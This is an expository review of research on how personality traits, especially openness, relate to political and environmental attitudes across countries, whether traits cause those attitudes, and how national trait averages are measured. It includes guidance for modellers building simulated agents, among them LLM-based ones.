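Openness predicts environmental attitudes better than it predicts conservatism. Soutter, Bates and Mõttus (2020), in *Big Five and HEXACO Personality Traits, Proenvironmental Attitudes, and Behaviors*, pooled 38 sources with 44,993 participants:

| Trait | Correlation with environmental attitudes | Correlation with environmental behaviour |
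|---|---|---|
| Openness | .22 | .21 |
| Honesty-humility | .20 | .25 |
| Agreeableness | .15 | .10 |
| Conscientiousness | .12 | .11 |
| Extraversion | .09 | .10 |

Openness correlates with environmental attitudes at .22, so the two share 4.8% of their variance, more than twice what openness shares with conservatism. Conscientious people are slightly more pro-environmental than average even though they are also slightly more conservative, so a simulation that derives environmental views from left-right position would get the direction of the link with conscientiousness wrong.

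Not all of these attitudes are political. Soutter and colleagues included feeling connected to nature and intending to recycle, neither of which implies support for a carbon tax. The correlations also varied with the samples' country, age and share of women. When they used all the traits together to predict attitudes in new samples, the predictions correlated with the real answers at about .44. The pooled correlations would imply a lower figure if the traits were uncorrelated (.37 with honesty-humility included), so traits and attitudes were probably linked unusually strongly in those samples.

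Traits also predict whether people take part in politics. *Mapping political trust and involvement in the personality space* (2022) reports a meta-analysis of 43 publications with 207,360 participants. Open and extraverted people were substantially more involved in politics, and neurotic people less. Political trust correlated only weakly with the Big Five. The results differed considerably between studies, and facets of the same trait had different patterns.

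A simulation of online debate or turnout needs rules for both who participates and which side they take. If people high in openness are more likely to speak up, the views expressed will be more open-minded than the population's, even if every agent's opinions are realistic.

Foreign policy gives a test of whether the same traits predict the same attitudes in similar countries. Gravelle, Reifler and Scotto, in *Personality Traits and Foreign Policy Attitudes*, surveyed between 2,300 and 5,921 people in each of six Western democracies. They estimated how many SDs an attitude changes when a trait rises by one SD and the other four traits stay the same:

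| Trait | Attitude | Countries with a clear link | Change in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Favours international cooperation | All six | .13 to .36 |
| Conscientiousness | Favours redistribution to poorer countries | All six | −.24 to −.44 |
| Extraversion | Favours using military force | All except France | .11 to .18 |
| Openness | Favours using military force | US, Canada, Australia | −.14 to −.23 |
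| Openness | Favours international cooperation | US, UK | .17 to .19 |

Openness is the best of the five traits for predicting left-right position, but it is less consistent here than agreeableness. Gravelle and colleagues made 15 predictions for each of six countries, and 68 of the 90 succeeded (76%). Ten of the successes were predictions that a trait would have no effect, which are easier to get right with short questionnaires. Of the 78 predictions that named a direction, 58 succeeded (74%).

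In the United States, left-right ideology mediated more than 60% of the links from openness and conscientiousness to foreign policy views on cooperation and force. It mediated a smaller share, or none, in the other countries. Americans may be learning from their parties which foreign policy views go with their other views. This kind of learning also matters for economic attitudes.

### Why the link differs between countries

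Traits are less closely linked to conservatism outside WEIRD countries. This could be due to poorer measurement, different party systems, or differences in what people mean by "left" and "right".

Poor measurement is a serious possible explanation for differences between countries. Fatke (2017) used the World Values Survey to compare 21 countries from every continent, and found that the effects of personality varied considerably between them. But Vitriol, Larsen and Ludeke (2020), in *Just as WEIRD?*, warn that the survey's personality data seem to have "zero validity" outside a few WEIRD countries. If the questionnaire doesn't measure openness in a country, we can't conclude from a missing link there that openness is unrelated to political attitudes.

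Vitriol and colleagues avoided this problem by studying 1,086 people in the Netherlands who all answered the same 50 personality items in Dutch. The sample included 373 people of Dutch origin and first- and second-generation immigrants from Western and non-Western countries. Every trait had a reliability of at least .75 in every group. Most of the 250 correlations between traits and political measures were similar across groups. For example, openness correlated at .25 to .40 with political efficacy, the feeling that one can understand and influence politics.

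There were some exceptions. For example, openness was linked to more favourable views of European integration among people with a Western background, but the link was weaker and not significant among people with a non-Western background. With so many comparisons, a few such differences would arise by chance.

These results suggest that coming from a non-WEIRD country does not in itself change the link much, at least when the questionnaire works and everyone faces the same parties. But the sample was large enough to detect only fairly big differences between groups, such as a correlation of .20 versus zero. The study might well miss it if the usual correlation between openness and ideology disappeared completely among non-Western immigrants.

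### Countries where the left was the old order

In parts of Eastern Europe, the link between openness and the political left is reversed. Poor measurement is unlikely to explain this, because it makes correlations smaller but doesn't easily reverse them. *Psychological needs and values underlying left-right political orientation* (Thorisdottir, Jost and colleagues, 2007) analysed 19 countries in the European Social Survey. Openness was associated with the left in Western Europe and with the right in Eastern Europe, while a need for security had the opposite pattern. Open people favoured greater equality in both regions, although they tended to identify with opposite sides.

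Much of this evidence comes from questions about values, such as whether people prefer tradition and security to independence and excitement, rather than from Big Five questionnaires. People low in openness tend to prefer tradition, but values are more closely related to politics than traits are. These results are therefore a better guide to the direction of the link between the Big Five and political attitudes than to its strength.

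Eastern Europe is also not one region politically. Anna Aspelund of the University of Helsinki studied each country separately in *Political Conservatism and Left–Right Orientation in 28 Eastern and Western European Countries*, using more than 46,000 people in each of two survey rounds. Resistance to change went with the right in all 14 Western European countries in 2006 and in 13 of them in 2008. The formerly communist countries varied:

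| People who resist change tended to be | Countries |
|---|---|
| On the right in both years | Croatia, Slovenia |
| On the left in both years | Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Estonia, Slovakia |
| On neither side in either year | Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Russia |
| On different sides in the two years | Poland (right, then neither), Romania (left, then neither), Ukraine (right, then left) |

A change from "right" to "neither" may only mean that a weak correlation fell just short of statistical significance. Ukraine's complete reversal is harder to explain that way, and two years is too short a time for national character to change.

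Aspelund suggests that economic and political development explains part of the variation, since countries more like the West may also show a more similar link between personality and politics. Estonia doesn't fit this explanation. She also doubts that people in these countries use "left" and "right" as Western Europeans do. Religion, ethnicity or views about democracy may separate the two sides more than economic conflict does.

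Hadarics, in *Conservation Motivation, Social Equality and Left-Right Ideological Preferences*, separates cultural from economic equality. In 2012 data, people who disliked change were less supportive of cultural equality in both halves of Europe, but dislike of change was related to views on economic equality only in Central and Eastern Europe. Economic equality was the familiar arrangement there, so people attached to the familiar could take a left-wing position by defending it.

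The meaning of the labels thus explains the Eastern reversals better than measurement does, but measurement may well explain the weak correlations in many non-WEIRD samples. The effect of party systems is hard to separate from that of labels, because people learn what "left" means largely from the parties that use the word.

### People who follow politics and people who do not

Johnston, Lavine and Federico (2017) argue in *Open versus Closed* that some groups of Americans who crave security support the welfare state because it protects people from misfortune, while other groups who crave security oppose it because conservatives do.

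People who pay little attention to politics judge economic policy by what it would do for them. Those with closed personalities dislike risk and want protection, so they lean left on economics, while open people are more comfortable with markets. People who follow politics closely first choose a side on cultural issues, then adopt its economic views as part of their identity. Closed people are drawn to traditional positions on religion, immigration or gender roles, so they side with conservatives and come to support free markets, while open people side with the left and come to support redistribution.

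| | Follows politics closely | Pays little attention |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Economic left | Economic right |
| Closed | Economic right | Economic left |

Malka and Soto (2015), in *Rigidity of the Economic Right?*, explain the process with the idea of a political menu, in which parties and commentators present certain social and economic views as a package. People who hear this often enough first come to call themselves conservative because of their social views, then adopt the economic views that conservatives are supposed to hold. People who rarely hear it are free to combine traditional morals with support for generous pensions.

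*Do needs for security and certainty predict cultural and economic conservatism?* (2014) reports that, among more than 70,000 people in 51 nations, those who valued security and tradition were consistently conservative on social issues but slightly left-wing on economics. Malka and Soto add that only politically engaged people in countries where attitudes usually line up from left to right consistently combined these values with right-wing economics. These findings are evidence against the rival view that political knowledge simply helps people find the ideology that suits their personality. If that view were right, following politics should strengthen whatever tendency is already there.

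They also cite an experiment by Christopher Johnston and Julie Wronski that supports the role of parties more directly. Americans who wanted security favoured conservative social policies whether or not the question mentioned a party, but they were more likely to favour right-wing economic policies when the question presented these as typical of Republicans.

Ollerenshaw and Johnston (2022), in *The Conditional Relationship of Psychological Needs to Ideology*, repeated the test with five personality measures and a large American sample. They again found that closed people tended to be on the economic left if they were unengaged and on the economic right if they were engaged. Azevedo and colleagues had not found this reversal in 2019, but their measure of political knowledge asked whether earnings, health insurance and illegal border crossings had improved under President Obama. Democrats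 may get such questions right out of loyalty, so the measure partly separates people by party instead of knowledge.

The reversal also depends on the country. *The Effects of Needs for Security and Certainty on Economic Beliefs* covers 40,870 Europeans surveyed in 2016. Among unengaged people, a need for security went with left-wing economic views. Among engaged people, the result depended on the type of welfare state:

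| Type of welfare state | Economic views of engaged people who want security |
|---|---|
| Liberal, Continental | Right-wing |
| Southern | Right-wing in 2016, no clear link in 2018 |
| Nordic | No clear link |
| Eastern | Left-wing |

This fits the menu idea, because politically engaged people in different countries hear different accounts of what the welfare state is for. So a modeller can't assume that the American pattern holds when simulating Sweden.

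Gerber and colleagues found that Americans high in openness are economically liberal, but they surveyed registered voters, who are probably more politically engaged than other adults. The result may not hold for people who never vote.

### Race and threat

Gerber and colleagues also found that the links between traits and ideology differed substantially between Black and white Americans. According to Wikisum, they had reasons to expect this. Conscientious people may oppose welfare because they think hard work is enough to escape poverty, but Black Americans more often attribute poverty to how society is organised. Openness could also have a different effect in a mostly liberal community, where open-minded people may be the ones who question liberal views.

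The writer of the notes read the same graphs more simply, as showing that personality predicts ideology less well among Black respondents. If openness leads Black Americans to question liberalism, a simulation should give the effect a different direction for them, but if the link is merely weaker, it should use a smaller coefficient and more individual variation. *Reassessing the Effects of Personality on Political Attitudes and Behaviors* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the research, also reports differences between men and women.

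Whether threat changes the link between openness and political attitudes is less certain. In 2012, Sibley, Osborne and Duckitt found a weaker link in countries with more violent crime and unemployment. They suggested that danger pushes whole societies to the right. On one reading, open people should move furthest, since closed people already see the world as dangerous. Negativity bias theory predicts the opposite, that closed and conscientious people should move because they notice threats more.

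In *Testing Theories of Threat, Individual Difference, and Ideology*, Cassario and Brandt report largely negative results, which count against both predictions. They followed 11,189 Dutch people through up to 14 survey waves between 2007 and 2023, and compared 11 measures of their politics with national unemployment, immigration, homicide and the Covid-19 pandemic. They also analysed repeated surveys of 9,040 Americans.

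Following the same people over time gives stronger evidence about change than comparing countries, because dangerous countries differ from safe ones in many other ways. But everyone in the Dutch panel is assigned the same unemployment figure in a given year, so there are at most 14 values to compare. Cassario and Brandt also calculated their chances of detecting a shift of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they could have missed smaller shifts.

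### One rule for every agent

A simulation that uses one trait-to-ideology rule for everyone can reproduce the average correlation but misrepresent the link for most of its agents. For example, if openness correlates at −.20 with economic conservatism in the politically engaged half of a population and at .10 in the other half, and the halves are otherwise alike, the overall correlation is −.05. A modeller who applies −.05 to everyone gives the link a quarter of its true strength among engaged agents and the wrong sign among the rest.

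The repair is to let the coefficient depend on engagement. With all measures in SDs, the modeller could write:

economic conservatism = (−0.05 − 0.15 × engagement) × openness + individual difference

An agent one SD above average in engagement then has a coefficient of −.20, and an agent one SD below has a coefficient of .10. These numbers are invented. Real ones would have to come from a survey that measures engagement in the country in question. Social conservatism would need its own equation.

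For differences between countries, it helps to generate opinions on issues first and calculate left-right position afterwards:

left-right position = a × social conservatism + b × economic conservatism + individual difference

The weights a and b describe what "right" means in a country. In most of Western Europe both would be positive. In a country where defenders of tradition call themselves left-wing, a could be negative, so open agents would be further right even though their opinions on social issues were the same as elsewhere. A model that maps openness directly to left-right position can't represent this difference without changing the agents' psychology.

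LLM agents have no visible coefficient linking traits to attitudes that modellers could adjust. People who write about politics are probably more engaged than average, so a model trained on their writing may give every agent the views of an engaged person. Modellers can check this by giving two agents the same trait scores, describing one as reading political news every day and the other as never reading it, and comparing their answers on taxes and pensions. They would need to repeat the comparison for each country they simulate.

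## Whether traits cause political attitudes

Open people tend to be slightly less conservative, at least in Western countries, but openness may not be the cause. Studies that follow adults over several years provide little evidence that a change in someone's openness changes their politics. Genes or early experiences could affect both, and some people may describe their personality in a way that suits their politics. These possibilities matter whenever an agent's traits change during a simulation.

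### The argument from timing

According to *A critical evaluation and research agenda*, most of the evidence on whether traits cause political attitudes comes from surveys in which adults describe both their personality and their politics only once, which leaves the direction of influence open. The usual argument that traits influence politics, and not the reverse, is that traits come first. They appear in early childhood, are partly heritable and remain fairly stable, whereas people form political views later, in response to parties and events.

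Hatemi and Verhulst (2015), in *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits*, dispute each part of the argument. Twin studies find genetic influences on political attitudes as well as on traits, so heritability gives neither of them priority. Researchers who showed pictures to preschool children found early political attitudes before the children started school. (Hatemi and Verhulst count sharing and taking turns as political dispositions, which is a generous definition.)

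To compare stability, they used two groups of Australian twins and their siblings. In the first, 7,610 people aged 19 to 78 answered questions in 1980, and 5,904 of them answered again about ten years later. In the second, 1,061 people took part at ages 16 to 19, and 300 twin pairs took part again a decade later. A stability of 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to the others.

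| Measure | Stability in adults | Stability from adolescence |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .78 | .73 |
| Neuroticism | .73 | .74 |
| Conscientiousness | – | .74 |
| Agreeableness | – | .56 |
| Openness | – | .53 |
| Social attitudes | .82 | .52 |
| Religious attitudes | .84 | – |

Adults' attitudes were slightly more stable than their traits. In the younger group, openness was the least stable of the five traits, although researchers most often credit it with shaping political attitudes. The younger group's stability figures are probably too low, because the participants answered different questionnaires as teenagers and as adults. Even so, the results don't support the idea that traits are fixed and opinions changeable.

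### Differences between people and changes within them

Panel studies question the same people repeatedly, so researchers can compare people with each other and also track how each person changes. Suppose Ruth scores 4.5 on openness every year and is always on the left, while Karl scores 2.5 and is always on the right. Comparing them shows a link between openness and politics, but neither of them has changed. Now suppose Karl's openness rises to 3, and a year later he is less conservative than usual. This change within a person is closer to what people mean when they say that openness affects politics.

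The traditional cross-lagged panel model mixes the two comparisons. It predicts each measure from both measures in the previous round of the survey:

conservatism now = a × conservatism last time + b × openness last time + remainder

A second equation predicts openness in the same way. If b is negative, open people became less conservative than others who started with the same conservatism score. Researchers have often interpreted this as an effect of openness.

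But b can be negative even if openness has no effect at all. Suppose that everyone has a fixed level of openness and a fixed level of conservatism, and that their answers vary randomly around these levels from year to year. Conservatism scores correlate at .70 from one year to the next, and openness and conservatism correlate at −.145, whichever years one compares. Then

b = (−.145 + .70 × .145) / (1 − .145²) = −.04

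A conservatism score from a single year is an imperfect measure of a person's fixed level of conservatism, and their openness score adds a little information about that level. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that openness influences conservatism.

A newer version, the random-intercept model, separates each person's long-run average from the variation around it:

deviation in conservatism now = a × deviation in conservatism last time + b × deviation in openness last time + remainder

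Here b measures whether Karl tends to be less conservative than usual after he has been more open than usual. In the example with fixed levels, b would be zero. Karl's genes and upbringing can't produce a false effect either, as long as their influence on him stays the same throughout the study.

Danny Osborne and Chris Sibley applied both models to nine waves of the New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study, using more than 17,000 adults who had taken part at least three times. As in other studies, conservatives scored lower on openness on average. But in the random-intercept model, changes in openness did not predict later changes in conservatism, or vice versa. Osborne told Dolan (2020), in *Openness does not predict within-person changes in political beliefs*, that the view that personality comes first is "largely a methodological artefact".

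This is strong evidence that adults' politics don't regularly follow year-to-year changes in their openness. It is weaker evidence about the effects of stable differences between people. An adult's height hardly changes, so a panel study would find that changes in height don't predict who takes up basketball, even though tall people have an advantage at it. If openness works like height, the random-intercept model removes most of its effect along with everything else that stays constant. Yearly surveys could also miss an effect that appears and fades within weeks.

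### Effects before adulthood

Osborne suggests that personality may act earlier in life. A five-year-old's traits might influence which political ideas appeal to them as a teenager, and the traits and ideas might then persist without further influencing each other. His participants were all at least 18, so his study can't test this.

Two British studies followed 13,822 people in total from childhood. Bakker, one of the researchers, says in PsyPost's *Childhood personality might not predict political ideology in adulthood, new findings suggest* that personality at ages 5, 7 or 11 had no consistent link with political ideology in early or middle adulthood. A few earlier studies had found a link.

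If childhood openness affected politics only through adult openness, the link would be hard to detect. If the two correlated at .30, the expected correlation between childhood openness and adult conservatism would be .30 × −.145, or about −.04. Errors in measuring young children's personality could make it even weaker. One would expect a larger correlation if childhood openness had a lasting influence of its own, as Osborne's suggestion implies. The British results are therefore evidence mainly against a strong early effect.

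In the younger Australian group, Hatemi and Verhulst found that changes in openness between adolescence and young adulthood were unrelated to changes in political values, though a sample of 300 twin pairs could easily miss a small effect. Young people choose friends, courses and jobs partly according to their personality, and these choices could keep their political views in place even if their openness later changed. Hatemi and Verhulst therefore go a little too far when they add that psychologists would have to revise personality theory radically if traits shaped politics in the teenage years and then stopped.

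### What twins can add

Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some respect, researchers attribute the difference to genes, on the assumption that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments. To study a link between personality and politics, they compare one twin's personality with the other twin's politics. The genetic part of the link is approximately

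2 × (correlation in identical pairs − correlation in fraternal pairs)

A genetic link doesn't rule out causation, because genes could affect a trait and the trait could then affect political attitudes. But causation would produce a different pattern from genes that affect both directly. Suppose a trait and an attitude correlate at .20 within the same person. Suppose also that genes account for half of the differences in the trait, and experiences that twins don't share account for the other half.

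| Explanation | Same person | One identical twin's trait and the other's attitude | The same for fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes affect both directly | .20 | .20 | .10 |
| The trait causes the attitude | .20 | .10 | .05 |

In the first row, the genetic part is 2 × (.20 − .10) = .20, which is the whole link. In the second row, it is only half the link, because experiences that change the trait also change the attitude. If one identical twin became more open than her sister after a year abroad, she should also have become less conservative. Real data are harder to interpret because trait scores contain random errors. These look like the effects of unshared experiences but can't influence anyone's politics, so they make a causal effect look more genetic than it is.

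In *Correlation not Causation* (2012), Brad Verhulst, Lindon Eaves and Peter Hatemi applied this kind of reasoning and concluded that shared genetic influences largely explained the link, rather than an effect of traits on attitudes. But they used Hans Eysenck's older personality scales instead of the Big Five, so they did not measure openness. The trait they discussed most was psychoticism, which combines tendencies such as tough-mindedness, risk-taking and impulsivity, and is not a diagnosis. One of the questions used to measure it is "Would you like other people to be afraid of you?"

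### The reversed codebook

The 2012 paper also reversed the scoring of political answers. Because of a faulty codebook, it treated high scores as conservative when they were liberal. It therefore reported that people high in psychoticism were more conservative, when they were more liberal. It also reported that people high in neuroticism or social desirability (the tendency to present oneself favourably) were more liberal, when they were more conservative.

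According to Retraction Watch, a website about corrections and retractions in science, Steven Ludeke and Stig Rasmussen pointed out the problem, which affected four papers. Verhulst, Hatemi and Martin (2016) explain in *Corrigendum to “The nature of the relationship between personality traits and political attitudes”* that the wrong direction had seemed plausible to them and to the reviewers. Some psychoticism questions resemble authoritarianism, which usually goes with conservatism.

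The correction reverses the direction of these links but doesn't change the division between genes and environment. Correlations of .20 and .10 become −.20 and −.10, and genes still account for all of each link. The error affected only the links with Eysenck's traits, so the later result for openness also stands. In the adult Australian group, after Hatemi and Verhulst's *Correction* (2015), a rise of one SD in psychoticism over ten years went with a small shift of about 0.07 SD in the liberal direction in social and religious attitudes.

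The statistician Andrew Gelman also criticized the causal analysis in the 2012 paper, telling Retraction Watch that it made no sense to him and objecting to its arbitrary rule for which correlations were large enough to consider. Ludeke accepts that the coding error doesn't affect the main conclusion, but points out that the reversed correlations were among the largest ever reported between personality and politics, and that researchers had cited them very often. A modeller who used those correlations would have reversed the relationship between personality and politics in the simulated agents.

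Newer twin studies include better measures. In *The genetic underpinnings of right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation*, Kleppestø, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024) studied the Big Five, right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), social dominance orientation (SDO) and policy opinions in 1,987 Norwegian twins. RWA and SDO shared some genetic influences with openness and agreeableness. However, policy opinions, such as support for deporting an ethnic minority, had more genetic overlap with RWA and SDO than with the Big Five. This remained true after the researchers accounted for genetic influences on the Big Five.

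Genes can therefore influence political attitudes only slightly through the Big Five, though these data are still compatible with a small causal effect of openness. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025) studied 1,440 German families in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, with three groups of twins aged 15, 21 and 27 on average. They also included parents and other siblings, which let them relax some of the assumptions of ordinary twin studies. But they examined the origins of RWA and SDO, not whether openness causes political attitudes.

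### Whether politics shapes personality

Politics may also influence personality, or at least how people describe it. *Reconsidering the Link Between Self-Reported Personality Traits and Political Preferences* (Bakker, Lelkes and Malka, 2021) suggests two ways this could happen. People spend time with others who share their politics and may pick up those people's habits. They also know what liberals and conservatives are supposed to be like, and may describe themselves accordingly, especially in a survey about politics.

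Bakker and colleagues used panel surveys from three countries to test whether personality affects political attitudes and whether political attitudes affect personality. For the Netherlands (2008–2019) and Germany (2015–2019), they treated low openness and high conscientiousness as two measures of a "closed" personality. The American data (2006–2014) did not include the Big Five, so they used authoritarianism, measured by whether people thought it more important for children to obey or to think for themselves.

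The table gives some of the clearer results from the traditional cross-lagged model. Each figure is the difference at the next wave, in SDs, associated with a one-SD difference at the previous wave. Where an entry has two figures, they are for two successive intervals.

| Country and political attitude | Closed personality predicting later right-wing attitude | Right-wing attitude predicting later closed personality |
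|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, immigration | .06, .07 | .03, .01 |
| Germany, left-right position | .02, .04 | .01, .02 |
| Germany, European integration | .04 | .02 |
| United States, abortion (authoritarianism only) | .08, .13 | .13, .14 |

The effects are small in both directions, and there were none for some other attitudes. In the American data, for example, neither authoritarianism nor party identification predicted later changes in the other.

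Most of the Dutch and German figures are also no larger than the .04 in the earlier example, where traits and politics did not influence each other. When Bakker and colleagues used the random-intercept model, they found no influence in either direction in any of the three countries. They distrust this result because their panels had only three waves, often years apart, and because influence within a single wave would push the estimates towards zero. The first objection applies less to the New Zealand study because it had nine waves.

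They also ran two experiments with American participants. In the first, 1,756 people who had already reported their politics returned about a week later. A randomly chosen group read that the survey was about politics and answered political questions, while the others answered questions about internet use. Everyone then completed a 15-item version of the BFI-2. If thinking about politics changes how people describe themselves, personality scores should match earlier political answers more closely in the political group.

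The match was slightly closer, but the main result missed the threshold for statistical significance that Bakker and colleagues had set in advance. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, was .08 instead of below .05. The result was statistically significant for political identity, a combination of party, ideological label and approval of President Trump (p = .03), but not for cultural attitudes (p = .27) or economic attitudes (p = .08).

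A second experiment, with 2,020 people, measured authoritarianism instead of the Big Five. The effect was significant only for ideological self-placement. The political questions made liberals report less authoritarian attitudes but did not affect conservatives. Combining both experiments gave a significant result (p = .02), but the researchers had not planned this analysis.

The experiments therefore give modest evidence that political surveys can change how people describe their personality. A survey that asks about politics first may exaggerate the link between personality and politics. But a few political questions don't change anyone's politics, and people can answer a personality questionnaire differently without their personality having changed.

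To directly test the usual theory that traits cause political attitudes, researchers would have to raise some people's openness and track whether their political attitudes change. Bakker and colleagues cite interventions that have changed people's traits, so such an experiment may be possible.

### Openness items about politics

The "values" facet of the NEO has political items besides the one on religious authorities. Agreeing that "laws and social policies should change to reflect the needs of a changing ..." raises the openness score, and agreeing that "letting students hear controversial speakers can only confuse and mislead them" lowers it. Other openness items, such as "Watching ballet or modern dance bores me", have no obvious political content.

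Hatemi and Verhulst used the eight items of the values facet to measure teenagers' political values, and other items to measure their openness. So the same answer can count as personality in one study and as politics in another. If someone changes her mind about controversial speakers, her openness and liberalism scores may both rise. A researcher could then mistake a single change of opinion for an effect of personality on politics.

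Even one political facet can change the correlation considerably. Suppose that an openness scale has six facets, which correlate at .30 with one another. Five of them correlate at −.08 with conservatism, and the values facet at −.40. The whole scale then correlates with conservatism at

(5 × −.08 − .40) / √(6 + 30 × .30) = −.21

Without the values facet, the correlation is −.12.

Overlap between personality and political questions doesn't explain the whole link. According to *Tell Me Who You Vote for*, the values facet may inflate correlations, but most commonly used questionnaires clearly don't have this problem. In the facet studies, curiosity and an interest in art also correlated with liberalism. Removing political items makes the correlation easier to interpret but does not show what causes it.

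### Changing an agent's openness

In a simulation, unlike in a survey, a modeller can change an agent's openness and see what happens to its politics. But the result depends on the causal assumptions in the program. The table shows three programs that produce nearly identical correlations between openness and conservatism. All measures are in standard deviations.

| Assumption | Rule | Result of raising openness by 1 SD |
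|---|---|---|
| Openness affects politics | conservatism = −0.145 × openness + 0.99 × individual difference | Conservatism falls by 0.145 SD |
| Politics affects openness | openness = −0.145 × conservatism + 0.99 × individual difference | No change in conservatism |
| An early influence affects both | openness = 0.38 × early influence + 0.92 × individual difference; conservatism = −0.38 × early influence + 0.92 × another individual difference | No change in conservatism |

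A survey of the agents could not distinguish these programs, because all three have the same expected conservatism among agents who happen to be open, written E(conservatism | openness). They differ in the conservatism expected after making agents open, written E(conservatism | do(openness)). Surveys of real people provide the first quantity. A modeller who uses it in place of the second has assumed that openness causes political attitudes.

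A modeller might change "low in openness" to "high in openness" in an LLM agent's persona prompt. If the agent's politics change consistently and nothing else changes, the new wording caused the difference. But this is an experiment on the language model, which may simply produce what it associates with a different kind of person. The comparison would then resemble the one between Ruth and Karl more than a change within Karl. The model may also treat "openness" as a description of the agent's politics.

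These assumptions can affect a simulation even if the modeller never intervenes. Openness tends to rise in adolescence, peak in young adulthood and then decline, according to research that Hatemi and Verhulst cite. A program that recalculates politics from openness every year will make agents more conservative as they age, without any evidence that declining openness has this effect in real people. The modeller can avoid this by using openness only once, to draw each agent's starting attitudes with the right correlation, and then letting attitudes change through events and contact with other agents.

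A modeller who wants to study a change in openness should run the simulation under different causal assumptions. Suppose an arts programme raises average openness by 0.5 SD. Average conservatism falls by about 0.07 SD if the causal coefficient is −0.145, but does not change if the coefficient is zero, a value that fits the New Zealand results better.

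## Measured trait differences between social groups, and stereotypes about them

Personality varies far more among people of the same nation, sex or age than between the averages of these groups. Questionnaires show modest, fairly consistent differences between women and men and between younger and older adults. The differences they show between nations are weak evidence about personality, because they depend heavily on how people answer questionnaires. Popular beliefs about national character don't match the measured averages at all, and researchers disagree about which of the two is wrong.

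### How much nations differ

Schmitt, Allik and colleagues (2007), in *The Geographic Distribution of Big Five Personality Traits*, gave the 44-item BFI to 17,837 people in 56 nations. The table shows the share of each trait's variance that lies between nations, and the gap between the lowest and highest national averages in American standard deviations.

| Trait | Variance between nations | Lowest average | Highest average | Gap in SDs |
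|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3% | South Korea | Serbia | 0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 5% | DR Congo | Japan | 1.3 |
| Openness | 7% | Japan | Chile | 1.3 |
| Agreeableness | 9% | Ukraine | DR Congo | 1.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 9% | Japan | DR Congo | 1.8 |

Even for conscientiousness, 91% of the variance is among people of the same nation and 9% is between nations. National averages therefore have a standard deviation (SD) of √0.09, or 0.3, when the SD of all people together is 1. In a nation 0.3 SD above the world average, about 62% of people are more conscientious than the average person worldwide.

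The countries at the extremes differ much more, but these differences are hard to believe. In these data, the Japanese average 1.2 SD lower in conscientiousness than Americans, and a randomly chosen Congolese respondent scores higher than a randomly chosen Japanese one about 91% of the time. South Korea has the second-lowest average. Schmitt and colleagues point out that hardly anyone thinks East Asians lack the will to work hard.

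Some of the differences come from who was sampled. The French sample of 136 college students looked unusually introverted, although France scored near the middle on other questionnaires. Swiss respondents scored about half a standard deviation higher on openness than Germans, but they were four years younger on average, and the German sample included people who weren't students. In an earlier study of 7,974 people in German-speaking countries, country explained only 1.1% of the variance in openness.

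The choice of questionnaire matters even more. Schmitt and colleagues compared their BFI averages with NEO PI-R averages for 27 of the cultures. The correlations were about .45 for extraversion, conscientiousness and neuroticism, .27 for openness and .22 for agreeableness. When the same individuals answer both questionnaires, the correlations are usually above .60. National openness on the BFI correlated best with national extraversion on the NEO PI-R (.73). A modeller who looks up which nations are "open" may therefore get a list of nations that score high on extraversion in another questionnaire.

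National averages are clearly more than random noise. *Personality Profiles of Cultures* (McCrae and Terracciano, 2005) reports ratings of 12,156 people in 51 cultures by college students who knew them well. The averages were similar across age and sex groups, and they correlated with averages from self-ratings. In the 56-nation data, nations where men scored high on a trait also tended to be those where women did, with correlations of .52 to .82. But if everyone in a country shares a habit of answering cautiously, that habit would also produce agreement between men and women, and between self-ratings and ratings of friends.

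*Personality traits across countries* analyses 130,602 people in 22 countries and supports the view that countries differ little in personality. If so, errors of a few tenths of a standard deviation could easily change the order of countries, even though they would hardly matter in a comparison of individuals.

### Why national averages are hard to compare

People judge themselves against those around them. A woman who is always five minutes late may call herself unreliable in a town where everyone else is on time, and punctual in a town where everyone else is half an hour late. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect. A simple version is

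self-rating = own level − w × local average

where w is how far people adjust for their neighbours. The difference between two national averages then shrinks to (1 − w) times the true difference. If w is 0.8, a true gap of 0.5 SD shows up as 0.1 SD. If w is 1, every nation has the same average. This effect can hide a difference between nations, but it can't reverse one unless people overcorrect, so it doesn't fully explain why Japan comes last in conscientiousness.

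Answering habits could make two groups score differently on a trait even if they don't differ in the trait itself. *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) cites evidence that Japanese respondents use the ends of the scale less often than Americans, and that Asian respondents are less inclined to exaggerate their desirable traits. Suppose people in two countries are equally conscientious and would average 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but people in one country halve the distance between each answer and the midpoint. Their average falls to 3.5, and they look less conscientious than people in the other country.

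Researchers can look for such habits by asking people to rate fictional characters from short descriptions. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so if raters in one country call a character very conscientious and raters in another call her average, their standards probably differ. *Comparability of self reported conscientiousness across 21 countries* uses this method to compare standards, and *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* examines the habit of choosing extreme answers.

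Measurement invariance is the general condition for comparing groups. It means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each of them. For a single question, one can write

answer = a + b × trait + individual variation

Here b is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and a is the typical answer of someone whose trait level is zero. Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance:

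| Level | What must be the same in each group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which trait | The general structure |
| Metric | Also b | Correlations between traits and other things |
| Scalar | Also a | Averages |

Suppose an item's loading, b, is 0.5 in two countries, but its intercept, a, is 3.5 in one and 3.1 in the other, perhaps because the translation of "tidy" is a little stricter. The scores of people with identical traits will differ by 0.4 points, and a researcher who assumes scalar invariance will interpret this as a trait difference of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

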